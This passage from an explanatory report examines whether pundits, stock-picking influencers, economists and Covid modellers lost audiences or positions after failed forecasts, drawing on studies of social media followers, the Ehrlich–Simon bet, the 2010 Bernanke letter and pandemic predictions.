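The economist John Cochrane argues in the Cato Unbound debate that Tetlock asked the wrong kind of question. Economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, such as what a tax cut would do to growth, and Cochrane thinks a few firm principles work best for those. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly predicted in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would lead to stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy). Friedman did this without publishing quarterly inflation forecasts.

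Tetlock and Gardner think Cochrane's idea deserves a test but doubt that it would vindicate the hedgehogs. They also warn that conditional forecasts are very hard to score, because governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster imagined it, so the forecaster can say the conditions weren't met. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had suggested scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, though researchers would need many more forecasts to learn as much. He asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study, but expected him, like most academics, to demand a high price to compete in public.

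## Pundits and stock pickers on social media

On social media, people choose whom to follow, so a forecaster can build an audience without a television producer's help. Follower counts can therefore help show whether audiences want confident experts or producers only assume that they do, a question Tetlock's study left open.

A follower count is a rough measure of influence, because following an account is easy and some people follow a pundit to laugh at the predictions. But following can affect how people invest. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied a Nordic platform where investors can see each other's real trades. New users automatically followed some of the platform's employees, so Hull and Qi could separate influence from the tendency to follow people with similar tastes. They estimate that following someone increased the overlap between the two people's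 holdings by 3.8 percentage points, a large effect given that the average overlap was about 3.5%.

### Confident baseball predictions

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tested whether people will accept less accuracy in exchange for more certainty. They chose sport because a game has a result on a known date, whereas a stock picker can always say the price will eventually recover. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, they collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. They used pattern-matching software to find 1.6 million predictions among more than a billion tweets.

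They counted a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as saying that one team will "destroy" another rather than "beat" it. Among people who claimed sports expertise, they classed those with verified Twitter accounts as professionals and the rest as amateurs. Twitter verified the accounts of people known from television, radio or newspapers. They then estimated how popularity varied with accuracy and confidence, adjusting for factors such as the age of the account and how often it tweeted.

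| | Extra followers for perfect accuracy | Extra followers for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

Nobody predicts every game correctly, so the realistic reward for accuracy is even smaller than the table suggests. Anyone can use stronger verbs.

Confident professionals might gain followers because people like confidence, or because television networks book confident people and the exposure brings them followers. Amateurs have no network or newspaper to please, yet confidence was associated with at least as large a gain in followers for them. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public. That seems right, but producers could still be making the bias worse.

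The estimates are less reliable than one might expect from 1.6 million predictions. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts as examples, and each made between 9 and 39 predictions, too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. If most differences in accuracy were luck, followers had little reason to reward accuracy. The six accounts were right only 41 times out of 131, while guessing the winner of each game at random should have produced about 65. They may have been predicting something harder than single games, or the software may have misread some tweets. One of the six is Lou Holtz, a former football coach who was then a college football commentator, so the search for city names may have picked up tweets about other sports.

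A strong verb is also an imperfect sign of confidence. A fan who says the Tigers will "destroy" the Yankees may be no surer than one who says they will "win," just more entertaining. The data are correlational, so popularity could be making people bolder.

Smith and Wooten did not track whether people unfollowed an account after a wrong prediction, which is their study's biggest limitation for this report. They also estimated the effects of accuracy and confidence separately, so their results don't show whether the same error hurts a confident pundit more than a cautious one.

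### Telling skilled stock pickers from lucky ones

Investors have more to lose from bad predictions than baseball fans do, so they might be choosier about whom they follow. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finfluencers*, using 72 million tweets from over 29,000 accounts on StockTwits, a site similar to Twitter where people discuss stocks. The paper calls these users "finfluencers", short for financial influencers, though half of those with a known follower count had ten followers or fewer.

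For each tweet that was positive or negative about a stock, the researchers measured the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, after subtracting the return that its exposure to general market risks would predict. A rise after a positive tweet counted in the account's favour, as did a fall after a negative one. Averaging these results gave each account a measured return, which is partly luck:

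measured return = true skill + luck

The researchers estimated how much luck could have affected each account's results from how many tweets it had and how much its results varied. They assumed that an account's true skill could be positive, zero or negative, and calculated which mixture of the three would best explain the measured returns of all the accounts. From that mixture, they could calculate the probability that any particular account had real skill.

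For example, suppose two accounts each have a measured return of 3% a month. The first has a long, steady record, with a typical error of one percentage point. Putting the paper's estimates into its formula gives this account a 96% chance of being skilled. The second has an erratic record, with a typical error of five points, and its chance of being skilled is only 34%. It has a 47% chance of being a bad adviser who got lucky, because bad advisers are so common on the site.

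Kakhbod and colleagues estimate that 28% of the accounts had skill, 17% had none, and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning people would have done better ignoring them. Following the antiskilled accounts produced returns 2.3% a month below those expected for the stocks' risk.

The 55% figure depends heavily on the model. A simpler version, which fits the data worse, puts 27% of accounts in the antiskilled group and 56% in the group with no skill. The antiskilled share also drops to 28% if the researchers measure returns over one day instead of 20. But antiskilled accounts outnumber skilled ones in every version.

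Accounts with more followers were also less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled.

The advice on this site may be unusually bad. Kazempour told the podcast Line Your Own Pockets that he knew of no other setting that had produced so much bad advice. The paper cites estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editorial standards, are skilled, as are about 94% of professional analysts, whose employers can demote them for inaccuracy.

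UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media* describes a study by Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen of 231 YouTube channels with at least 10,000 subscribers each. For the typical channel, someone who bought its recommendations the day after each video and held them for a year would have trailed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 43 percentage points. Subscriber counts didn't predict which channels did better, whereas popularity on StockTwits was a bad sign. The YouTube study left out small channels, so this finding may not apply to them.

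### Why bad advisers have more followers

Part of the explanation on StockTwits is that people who post constantly are easier to notice. An account with ten times as many tweets had about five times as many followers. The most active accounts were also less likely to be skilled, so an audience that follows the most active accounts will tend to choose worse advisers, even if nobody wants bad advice.

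Kakhbod and colleagues also think people follow accounts whose investing style resembles their own. Antiskilled accounts tended to be too optimistic and to recommend stocks that had just gone up, both common mistakes among amateur investors. Earlier research found that StockTwits users who expect prices to rise tend to follow others who expect the same.

The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. It comes from follower counts, without data on who the followers were or how they invested. Accounts that chase rising stocks had slightly fewer followers than others, though they should have had more if people were looking for such accounts. Optimistic accounts had only slightly more. How active an account was predicted its popularity far better than either trait.

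Popularity may also make advice worse. *Social Audience Size as a Reference Point* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 12,000 people who shared their trades on a cryptocurrency platform. Each week for four weeks, the company running the platform secretly gave randomly chosen traders fake followers, one for those with nine or fewer followers and nine for those with more. They traded more often, borrowed more to do it and earned worse returns than the other traders. The effect was stronger among traders who had been doing well, perhaps because they thought their skill had attracted the new followers.

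The crypto experiment supports Tetlock's suspicion that fame makes experts more overconfident, at least for very small amounts of fame. Some of the popular StockTwits accounts may therefore have started giving bad advice after they became popular.

### Platforms with public track records

Followers on StockTwits would have had to read through an account's old tweets to find out how good its advice had been. A public track record might solve this problem. *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), the Swiss Finance Institute's summary of the StockTwits research, recommends that platforms track the quality of advice and verify who provides it.

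The Nordic platform that Hull and Qi studied already does something similar, showing each person's trades and rating each person from 0 to 3 by their returns relative to risk. Compared with people rated 0, those rated 1 had 10% more followers, those rated 2 had 15% more, and those rated 3 had 26% more. This is the opposite of the pattern on StockTwits, which suggests that people reward good results when they can easily see them. But the platforms differ in many other ways, and a high rating can be partly luck.

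The reward was also fairly small. People rated 0 had 144 followers on average, and the top rating was associated with only about 38 more. The hundred most-followed people had an average rating of 0.94, while anyone who performed above the median would have been rated at least 2. Many users evidently followed people for other reasons, such as sharing a country or a language.

Investment flows give a better measure of the penalty for doing badly. Röder and Walter (2019), in *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios*, examined more than 5,300 portfolios that amateur and professional traders ran publicly and other people could invest in. Money flowed to the very best performers, but among the rest, performance made almost no difference. A trader who fell from the top could therefore lose a lot of new investment, while going from mediocre to terrible had little effect. Investors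 also looked at returns without adjusting for risk, so a reckless trader who got lucky could attract as much money as a skilled one.

Confident traders attracted more money even when their results were public. LeCompte's *Social Trading Leader Overconfidence and Influence* summarises a 2018 study of 3,519 portfolios on a European platform by Daniel Czaja and Florian Röder. Czaja and Röder used the pronouns in traders' comments to identify those who took personal credit for their successes. These traders lost an average of 1.14% over the next 360 days, while unbiased traders gained 0.70%. Yet the money invested with the self-crediting traders grew by 23% more over the first 90 days. Most of the 360 days came after that growth was measured, so the result shows that overconfidence attracts investors, but doesn't show that it keeps them after a loss.

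Traders may also gain influence simply by talking to investors. In *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings*, Ammann and Schaub (2020) found that people copied a trader's portfolio more after the trader posted a comment, although the comments didn't help them choose portfolios that did better later. The response came mainly from investors whom researchers usually consider unsophisticated.

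### Do followers leave after a bad call?

The most direct test would be to record an account's followers before and after a failed prediction. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers only once, in February 2018, after their sample of tweets had ended. Hull and Qi had only a single snapshot of who followed whom, so neither study could show whether an account lost followers after a bad recommendation.

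Kakhbod and colleagues found that accounts which looked skilled before 2016 were no more likely than others to remain active from 2016 onwards, and accounts which looked antiskilled were no less likely to. Bad advice doesn't seem to have driven people off the site, although an account can stay active while losing its audience.

Baseball would be a good subject for the missing test. Play-off games are hard to predict, so it is close to random which confident fans turn out to be wrong. Researchers could record follower counts before and after each game and compare confident accounts that picked the winner with equally confident ones that picked the loser. Some followers might leave just because their team was out, so researchers could also track cautious accounts that picked the same losing team.

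Losing followers may not make a forecaster more careful. In the second half of the crypto experiment, the platform took fake followers away from some of the traders who had received them. Those traders became even more aggressive, which Xu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to win the audience back, and their returns got worse. The damage was greater for traders whose follower count lost a digit, for instance from three digits to two.

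## Failed economic predictions

For a few famous economic predictions that failed, it's possible to trace which jobs, prizes and audiences the forecasters kept over the following years. These case histories can't show how the forecasters would have done without the error. They also tend to feature people who survived their mistakes, though the economist Irving Fisher and the bank analyst Meredith Whitney are exceptions.

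### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich became famous in 1968 with *The Population Bomb*, which sold three million copies. He wrote, with barely any hedging, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade, but the mass starvation never came. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) credits him with being specific but thinks almost nothing of his judgement.

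The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find substitutes for anything that became scarce. He was little known at the time, and *Simon Says* (James, 2016) describes him watching Ehrlich on *The Tonight Show* at home and feeling helpless. In 1980, he challenged people like Ehrlich to choose any natural resource and any future date, and offered to bet that the price would fall by then.

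Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at 1980 prices, for a total of $1,000. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it (Meadows 1991). All five prices fell after inflation, and the metals together lost about 58% of their value. In October 1990, Simon opened an envelope containing a cheque for $576.07 and no note, according to Kestenbaum (2014).

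Ehrlich didn't need to be very confident to accept this bet. Prices can't fall below zero, so he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good* (2022) compares Simon to an investor who sells shares short. If the metals had been equally likely to double or halve in price, Ehrlich would have stood to win $1,000 or lose $500, a good bet for someone with no idea how prices would move.

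After losing the bet, Ehrlich said that it "doesn't mean anything". He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, which is the "wrong on timing" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts. Stubbornness wasn't limited to environmentalists. Meadows also describes a $100 bet that the climate sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser lost to the climate scientist James Hansen in the same year, over whether the world would soon have its warmest year on record. Ellsaesser thought that Hansen had "lucked out", and did not change his mind.

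### What the two men gained and lost

Ehrlich kept his post at Stanford, and Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) lists many honours. He received a MacArthur Fellowship and a share of the Crafoord Prize in 1990, the year he lost the bet. These awards don't prove that losing didn't hurt his standing, as people sometimes claim, because he didn't send the cheque until October and the judges may well have decided before they knew the result. The Crafoord also recognised his research on fragmented populations, not his predictions. Still, the judges would have known that the famines hadn't happened, and he won several big environmental prizes later in the 1990s. Holdren became President Obama's science adviser in 2009.

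Ehrlich also kept a public audience. In 2023 he was still warning on *60 Minutes* that humanity was unsustainable, according to MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*. After he died in March 2026, the journal *PNAS* published a tribute calling him a visionary. Demsas complains that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

The bet greatly raised Simon's profile. James reports that *Fortune* named him one of the "150 great minds of the 1990s" and *Wired* called him the "Doomslayer". But being right didn't win over his opponents. North (1998) writes in *Obituary* that Ehrlich's allies never forgave Simon, who was said to be embittered by how widely people disliked him. His admirers were bitter too, and *Julian Simon Remembered* points out that Ehrlich, not Simon, got the "genius award". Each man mostly kept the audience that already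 agreed with him, although Simon's became much larger.

Ehrlich's mistakes may have hurt other environmentalists more than they hurt him. In *The Two Bets*, Karpf draws on a history of the bet by Paul Sabin, who argues that the apocalyptic rhetoric of the 1970s led people to distrust later warnings from environmental scientists. Conservatives used Simon's win to argue against environmental regulation in general. Karpf is unsure whether the rhetoric was a mistake, because America's main environmental laws might not have passed without it. Nobody has measured either effect, but a study of Ehrlich's own career would miss both.

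### Why one lost bet is weak evidence

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reruns the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. For each period, it calculates whether a basket of the five metals, bought in equal dollar amounts at the start, rose in real price.

| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
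| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Ehrlich's side did badly in the actual bet partly because it began when an oil shock had pushed metal prices to a peak.

The 61.6% figure doesn't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity, because the 99 periods overlap heavily. A bet from 1950 to 1960, for example, shares nine years with one from 1951 to 1961. The data contain fewer than eleven separate decades, so 61.6% isn't clearly different from chance. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by McClintick and Emmett, which found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins and would also have won a single bet on the whole century.

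Suppose, as a made-up example, that these prices rise in 70% of decades if Ehrlich's general view is right and in 40% if Simon's is. A fall is then twice as likely under Simon's view (60% against 30%), so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should still give Ehrlich's a one in three chance after the prices fell. Even that may be too large a change. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to each other, not how much is left in total. If so, the bet hardly tested either view.

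The failed famine prediction is a stronger criticism of Ehrlich's record than the bet, although the bet makes a better story. If his theory made mass starvation in the 1970s 95% likely and a rival theory made it 5% likely, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should have given his a 5% chance after the starvation did not happen.

The economist Bryan Caplan defends the bet in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Ehrlich and Simon both accepted the measure in advance, so Caplan thinks it's absurd for the loser to say later that it was the wrong one. That's a fair criticism of Ehrlich, though agreeing on a test doesn't make it more informative. Caplan also thinks that betting improved Ehrlich's behaviour. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on subjects such as fisheries, farmland and AIDS deaths, and Caplan sees none of the old hyperbole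 in them.

Simon turned down all 15 of Ehrlich and Schneider's bets because he wanted to bet on human welfare, not on the conditions that might affect it. *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) finds that after ten years Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of them and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. It also finds that Simon would have won nearly all the bets he said he'd prefer, including those on life expectancy and food supply. Both sides had become good at choosing measures that suited them. Simon's refusal is much less famous than his win, and it doesn't seem to have hurt his reputation.

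### The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, the chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed was about to buy $600 billion of bonds to push down interest rates and help a weak economy. ThinkAdvisor's *Conservative Economists Call on Bernanke to Abandon QE2* (2010) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". They did not think the purchases would increase employment, and worried about distortions in financial markets.

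Consumer prices rose by about 3% in 2011 and by less than 2% in each of the next three years. Unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1% by the time Bloomberg News interviewed nine of the signatories for *Fed Critics Say 10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). Everyone who commented stood by the letter.

| Signatory | Response in 2014 |
|---|---|
| James Grant, newsletter publisher | There was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street instead of at the checkout |
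| John Taylor, Stanford economist | Everything the letter warned about had happened |
| David Malpass, former Treasury official | The letter was "correct as stated" |
| Niall Ferguson, historian | The letter mentioned only a "risk", and gave no date |
| Geoffrey Wood, economist | Everything had worked out, though they should have been more careful about timing |
| Douglas Holtz-Eakin, former head of the Congressional Budget Office | Core inflation would go above 2%, though he didn't know when |

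Holtz-Eakin also said, with admirable frankness, that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date".

Ferguson was right about the wording. The letter sounds alarming, but it warns of a risk of inflation rather than confidently forecasting it. Low inflation doesn't strictly refute that warning, since even a 10% chance would count as a risk. But if the signatories had meant only that inflation was a small risk, it's hard to see why they would have demanded that the Fed abandon the whole programme when unemployment was nearly 10%. The claim about employment was easier to test, but it also left some room for argument. Taylor asked for evidence that the bond buying had worked, and unemployment might have fallen without it. The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right* defended the letter by citing a 37% rise in the number of people on food stamps since the recovery began.

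In a scathing column, *Hawks crying wolf* (2014), the economist Paul Krugman noted that Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had warned about rising inflation every year from 2008 to 2013 and was now doing it again. Krugman could think of only one prominent person who had changed his mind, Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed. Both men left the Fed in 2015, so their jobs provide no evidence that Kocherlakota benefited from changing his mind or that Plosser suffered for not doing so.

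Several signatories later got more powerful jobs. Malpass became president of the World Bank in 2019. Kevin Hassett, then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, became chair of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers in 2017. Roytburg (2025), in *Who is Kevin Hassett?*, reports that Bernanke himself signed a letter supporting Hassett's nomination.

Hassett's career had already survived a much clearer forecasting error. He co-wrote *Dow 36,000* (1999), which, according to The Irish Times' *Trump and the Dow* (2025), said that share prices could "quadruple tomorrow and still not be too high". The Dow Jones index of large American companies was then a little over 10,000. He and his co-author expected it to reach 36,000 within about five years, but it fell to about 6,500 in 2009. Econbrowser's *Peer Reviewed Articles of Kevin Hassett on Monetary Policy* (2025)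 concedes that he was right some 22 years after the book was published. Inflation also surged in 2021, so one could argue that the 2010 letter had come true too.

In January 2026, Hassett was a front-runner to lead the Fed, according to Bloomberg's *NEC's Hassett Says He's Tough Enough to Win Arguments at the Fed* (2026). He didn't get the job. In November he was still running the White House's National Economic Council and denied a report that he was about to leave, according to Xinhua's *U.S. National Economic Council director denies report he's leaving White House* (2026). The economists who criticised him in Roytburg's article worried that he would do whatever Trump wanted, and didn't mention his old forecasts. A president choosing an adviser may care more about loyalty than accuracy, so Hassett's career is better evidence about politics than about how audiences in general treat error.

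### Temporary inflation and a certain recession

Krugman and many other economists wrongly expected the rise in US inflation in 2021 to pass quickly, as did the Fed's policymakers. In June 2021, the policymakers' median forecast for inflation in 2022 was 2.1%, but the actual figure was nearly 6%. Consumer price inflation, a slightly different measure, reached 9.1% in June 2022.

Some of them admitted the error. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, told senators in November 2021 that it was probably time to retire the word "transitory". Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, said on CNN the following May that she had been wrong about the path inflation would take. In July 2022, Krugman wrote a *New York Times* column titled "I Was Wrong About Inflation". He explained that he had expected households to save most of their stimulus cheques and local governments to spend their share slowly.

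Jerome Powell, Janet Yellen and Paul Krugman did not lose their positions over their failed inflation forecasts. The Senate confirmed Powell for a second term as Federal Reserve chair by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when inflation was above 8%. Yellen remained Treasury secretary until the Biden administration ended, and Krugman kept his column until he left the New York Times in December 2024. Anger about prices probably helped Democrats lose the 2024 election, but voters were reacting to the inflation itself, and most had likely never heard the forecasts.

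It's harder to say whether the admissions helped. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had also expected inflation to be temporary. When it fell in 2023 without a recession, he claimed vindication instead of apologising. Like Krugman, he has a Nobel prize and a large readership, and he doesn't seem to have lost respect or readers on the left as a result.

The economist Larry Summers got a lot of credit for warning in February 2021 that Biden's stimulus could cause the worst inflation in a generation. His forecast was less confident than people remember, since he soon put the chance of persistent high inflation at about one in three. In June 2022, he made the bolder claim that bringing inflation down would take something like five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. A year later, inflation was 3% and unemployment was still below 4%. Summers remained one of the most quoted economists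 in the country, and joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. His prominent success in 2021 may have mattered more to his reputation than the more confident forecast he got wrong.

Many other economists expected that bringing down inflation would cause a recession. In October 2022, a model built by Bloomberg's economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* that month gave an average of 63%. The economy instead grew by more than 2% in 2023. The 100% forecast has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, while a 63% forecast has a score of about 0.4.

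Michael Gapen, Bank of America's chief US economist, publicly dropped his recession forecast in August 2023, earlier than most of his rivals. Morgan Stanley hired him for the equivalent job the next year. Anna Wong, who led the Bloomberg team, also kept her job, although she went on warning of a downturn into the autumn of 2023. So many forecasters had made the same mistake that firing them would have left few replacements. Hong and Kubik found hints that brokerages also forgive stock analysts for shared mistakes.

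### Irving Fisher and Meredith Whitney

Irving Fisher of Yale was probably the most famous economist in America when he said, in October 1929, that stock prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He expected the market to be much higher within months. The crash began about a week later, and by 1932 the Dow had fallen almost 90% from its peak. Fisher kept predicting a recovery as prices fell. He had borrowed money to buy shares and lost perhaps $10 million. Yale then bought his house so he could keep living there.

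Fisher eventually revised his views. In 1933, he published a theory of how falling prices make debts harder to repay, which forces people to sell and pushes prices down further. Economists now consider it one of his best ideas, and Bernanke built on it in his own work on the Depression, but few people paid attention to it at the time. Fisher kept his professorship until he retired in 1935, so a researcher who looked only at his job would have missed the collapse of his public reputation. His error may have contributed to that collapse, but so may his campaigns for causes like Prohibition and eugenics, and younger economists' shift toward John Maynard Keynes.

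Meredith Whitney became famous for predicting in October 2007, as an analyst at the investment bank CIBC World Markets, that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. It did so a few months later. In December 2010, after starting her own research firm, she told *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asked about timing, she said it would be something to worry about within the next 12 months. Investors, who were already nervous, pulled billions of dollars out of municipal bond funds.

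Municipal bond defaults in 2011 came to a few billion dollars. Whitney could say that she had given a date only for when defaults would become a worry, not for the defaults themselves, and she later treated the problems of cities like Detroit, which went bankrupt in 2013, as support for her view. This excuse was about as good as Ferguson's but much less effective. Newspapers brought up her prediction almost every time they mentioned her. She went on to run a hedge fund, which lost money and closed in 2015.

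It isn't clear why Fisher and Whitney lost influence when Ehrlich and the signatories of the 2010 letter did not. They were speaking to investors, who could quickly see the results in their own accounts and had no political reason to defend either forecaster. But two of the letter's signatories, Seth Klarman and Paul Singer, also had investors to answer to, and they went on running large and successful hedge funds whose clients could judge them by their returns. Whitney's fund lost money and Fisher lost his own fortune, so neither could point to results that made the bad forecast look like an exception.

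Whitney's loss of influence was also temporary. By 2023, she had restarted her research firm, and reporters were again quoting her predictions, this time about house prices. They often introduced her as the analyst who had foreseen the trouble at Citigroup.

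## Pandemic predictions

Economic forecasters can often claim they were just early, because proving them wrong may take years. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments published death counts daily, so anyone could see within weeks that some prominent forecasts had failed. Two of the forecasters who were wrong later ran American health agencies.

### How well experts predicted the pandemic

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, report the predictions that 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the UK public made in April 2020. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about the end of the year, giving for each a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

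| | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

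If both groups had been well calibrated, every figure in the last two columns would be close to 75%. Both were overconfident, the public much more so. Some members of the public found the instructions confusing, but even the quarter with the best numeracy scores did much worse than the experts. The outcomes for infections and death rates are estimates, so some of the grades could be wrong. The death count is the most reliable of the four outcomes, and the experts' ranges did worst on it.

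Members of the public thought that the virus was much deadlier than it was and that far fewer people would catch it than did. These errors partly cancelled out, so their median guess for deaths wasn't very far from the experts', though both were much too low. Underestimating the death toll was therefore a common mistake in April 2020, and a well-known forecaster who made it may not have been much worse than the typical expert.

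Formal models often did badly too. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models listed on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were less accurate than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Tetlock's political experts had also struggled to beat a similar rule.

### Forecasts and worst-case scenarios

On 16 March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his team at Imperial College London published a model that projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures". Both countries took measures, so the actual death tolls can't refute these figures, though critics have often called them failed forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends such figures as worst cases, and adds that a dire prediction can make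 people more careful and so prevent the predicted deaths.

That defence is fair, but it would work equally well for a bad model. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, object to modellers who credit lockdowns with the whole difference between projected and actual deaths. To test a scenario properly, researchers would need a similar country whose government did nothing and whose residents didn't change their behaviour on their own, and no such country existed.

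Ferguson also made testable forecasts. On 25 March 2020, two days after Britain's lockdown began, he told a parliamentary committee that the country's deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The total passed 75,000 by the end of the year. In July 2021, as England lifted its remaining restrictions, he told the BBC that it was "almost inevitable" that cases would reach 100,000 a day. They peaked at about half that and began to fall within days. (They passed 100,000 in December, after the omicron variant arrived.) Ferguson said afterwards that he was happy to be wrong in the right direction, much like the experts who told Tetlock they had made the right mistake.

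So Ferguson's worst early miss was too low, though critics know him for scaremongering. Some of that reputation comes from older work and careless grading. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), describes how the columnist John Fund listed the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges for earlier outbreaks and noted that fewer people had died. The upper end of a range is supposed to be too high most of the time. Ferguson's range for British deaths from mad cow disease ran from 50 to 150,000, and the eventual number was near the bottom. A range that wide is very unlikely to miss, but it would give a minister little help in deciding what to do.

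Ferguson resigned from the government's main scientific advisory group in May 2020, after a newspaper reported that a woman had visited him at home during the lockdown, against the rules he had helped to justify. He kept his professorship at Imperial and went on advising the government through another committee. His resignation was his one clear loss of office, and because it was over the visit rather than a wrong forecast, it is not evidence that his forecasts reduced his influence.

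The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington produced the forecasts that the White House followed most closely in the spring of 2020. On 8 April it projected about 60,000 American deaths by early August. The death count passed 60,000 before the end of April, and in early May the institute more than doubled its projection. It had also greatly overestimated the need for hospital beds. Ioannidis and colleagues show that its forecast of beds needed in Tennessee fell from 15,500 to 1,232 within about a week.

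Gelman thinks that the IHME model had "lots of problems" and that the media sometimes presented its forecasts uncritically. Journalists kept quoting the model, and the institute published new projections until the end of 2022. Frequent updates may have protected the institute's influence, because each new projection replaced the last one on the website and visitors had to look elsewhere to find out how wrong the earlier ones had been.

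### John Ioannidis

Before the pandemic, the Stanford professor John Ioannidis was famous for exposing weak research. Undark's *On Covid-19, a Respected Science Watchdog Raises Eyebrows* (2020) recalls that *The Atlantic* had suggested he might be one of the most influential scientists alive. On 17 March 2020, he wrote in the medical news site STAT that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data. In a passage that Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of bad medical research, later reproduced, he assumed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3% of those infected would die:

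330 million × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 10,000 deaths

Ioannidis and colleagues call it a "strawman" to treat the figure of 10,000 deaths as a prediction. They say the essay gave two extremes, 10,000 and 50 million deaths, to show how little anyone knew. They're right that Ioannidis began the lower estimate with "if we assume". But he called its 0.3% fatality rate a "mid-range guess", and 1% was a strangely low share of people to be infected by a contagious virus to which almost nobody was immune. Readers could easily have thought that 10,000 deaths was a likely outcome.

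His next estimate, on 9 April, is harder to defend. He said that Covid would probably cause "fewer than 40,000 deaths this season in the USA", adding that he was relying on limited testing data. Science-Based Medicine reported that almost 22,000 Americans had already died, 1,921 of them that day. At that pace, the total would pass 40,000 in less than ten days. By 23 June, the death toll was 116,400, according to his paper with Cripps and Tanner.

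The first version of that paper, from 11 June, blamed other people's models and suggested that forecasting had survived because bad predictions "typically lacked serious consequences". Gelman complained that it omitted Ioannidis's own failed estimate. A revision later that month admitted that his forecasts had failed too.

Ioannidis's peers had begun to think less of him before then. In April 2020, he and 16 colleagues estimated from antibody tests in Santa Clara County, California, that Covid killed only 0.12 to 0.2% of the people it infected. They had recruited 3,330 people, mostly through Facebook advertisements, and 50 tested positive, some perhaps falsely. Undark notes that about 15,400 people had already died in New York City. At a death rate of 0.12%, that would have required more than 12.5 million infections in a city of 8.3 million people. A geneticist told Undark that "pretty much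 no one with statistical acumen" believed such studies. In the same week, Ioannidis appeared on three Fox News programmes.

He therefore lost respect among some scientists while gaining an audience among people who opposed lockdowns. An opinion piece in Undark (2020) complained that the comments about him gave no hint of how distinguished he was. He kept his chair at Stanford, and universities still use his group's annual list of the world's most-cited scientists. Citations would be a poor measure of whether he lost influence, because most of his are for work published before 2020, which other researchers need to cite whatever they think of his forecasts.

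### Jay Bhattacharya and Marty Makary

Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist at Stanford, was a senior author of the Santa Clara study. In March 2020, he and his colleague Eran Bendavid argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the virus might be much less deadly than people feared. The College Fix, a news site about universities, quotes their calculation that if about six million Americans had caught the virus by 9 March, the 499 deaths recorded two weeks later implied a death rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate for flu.

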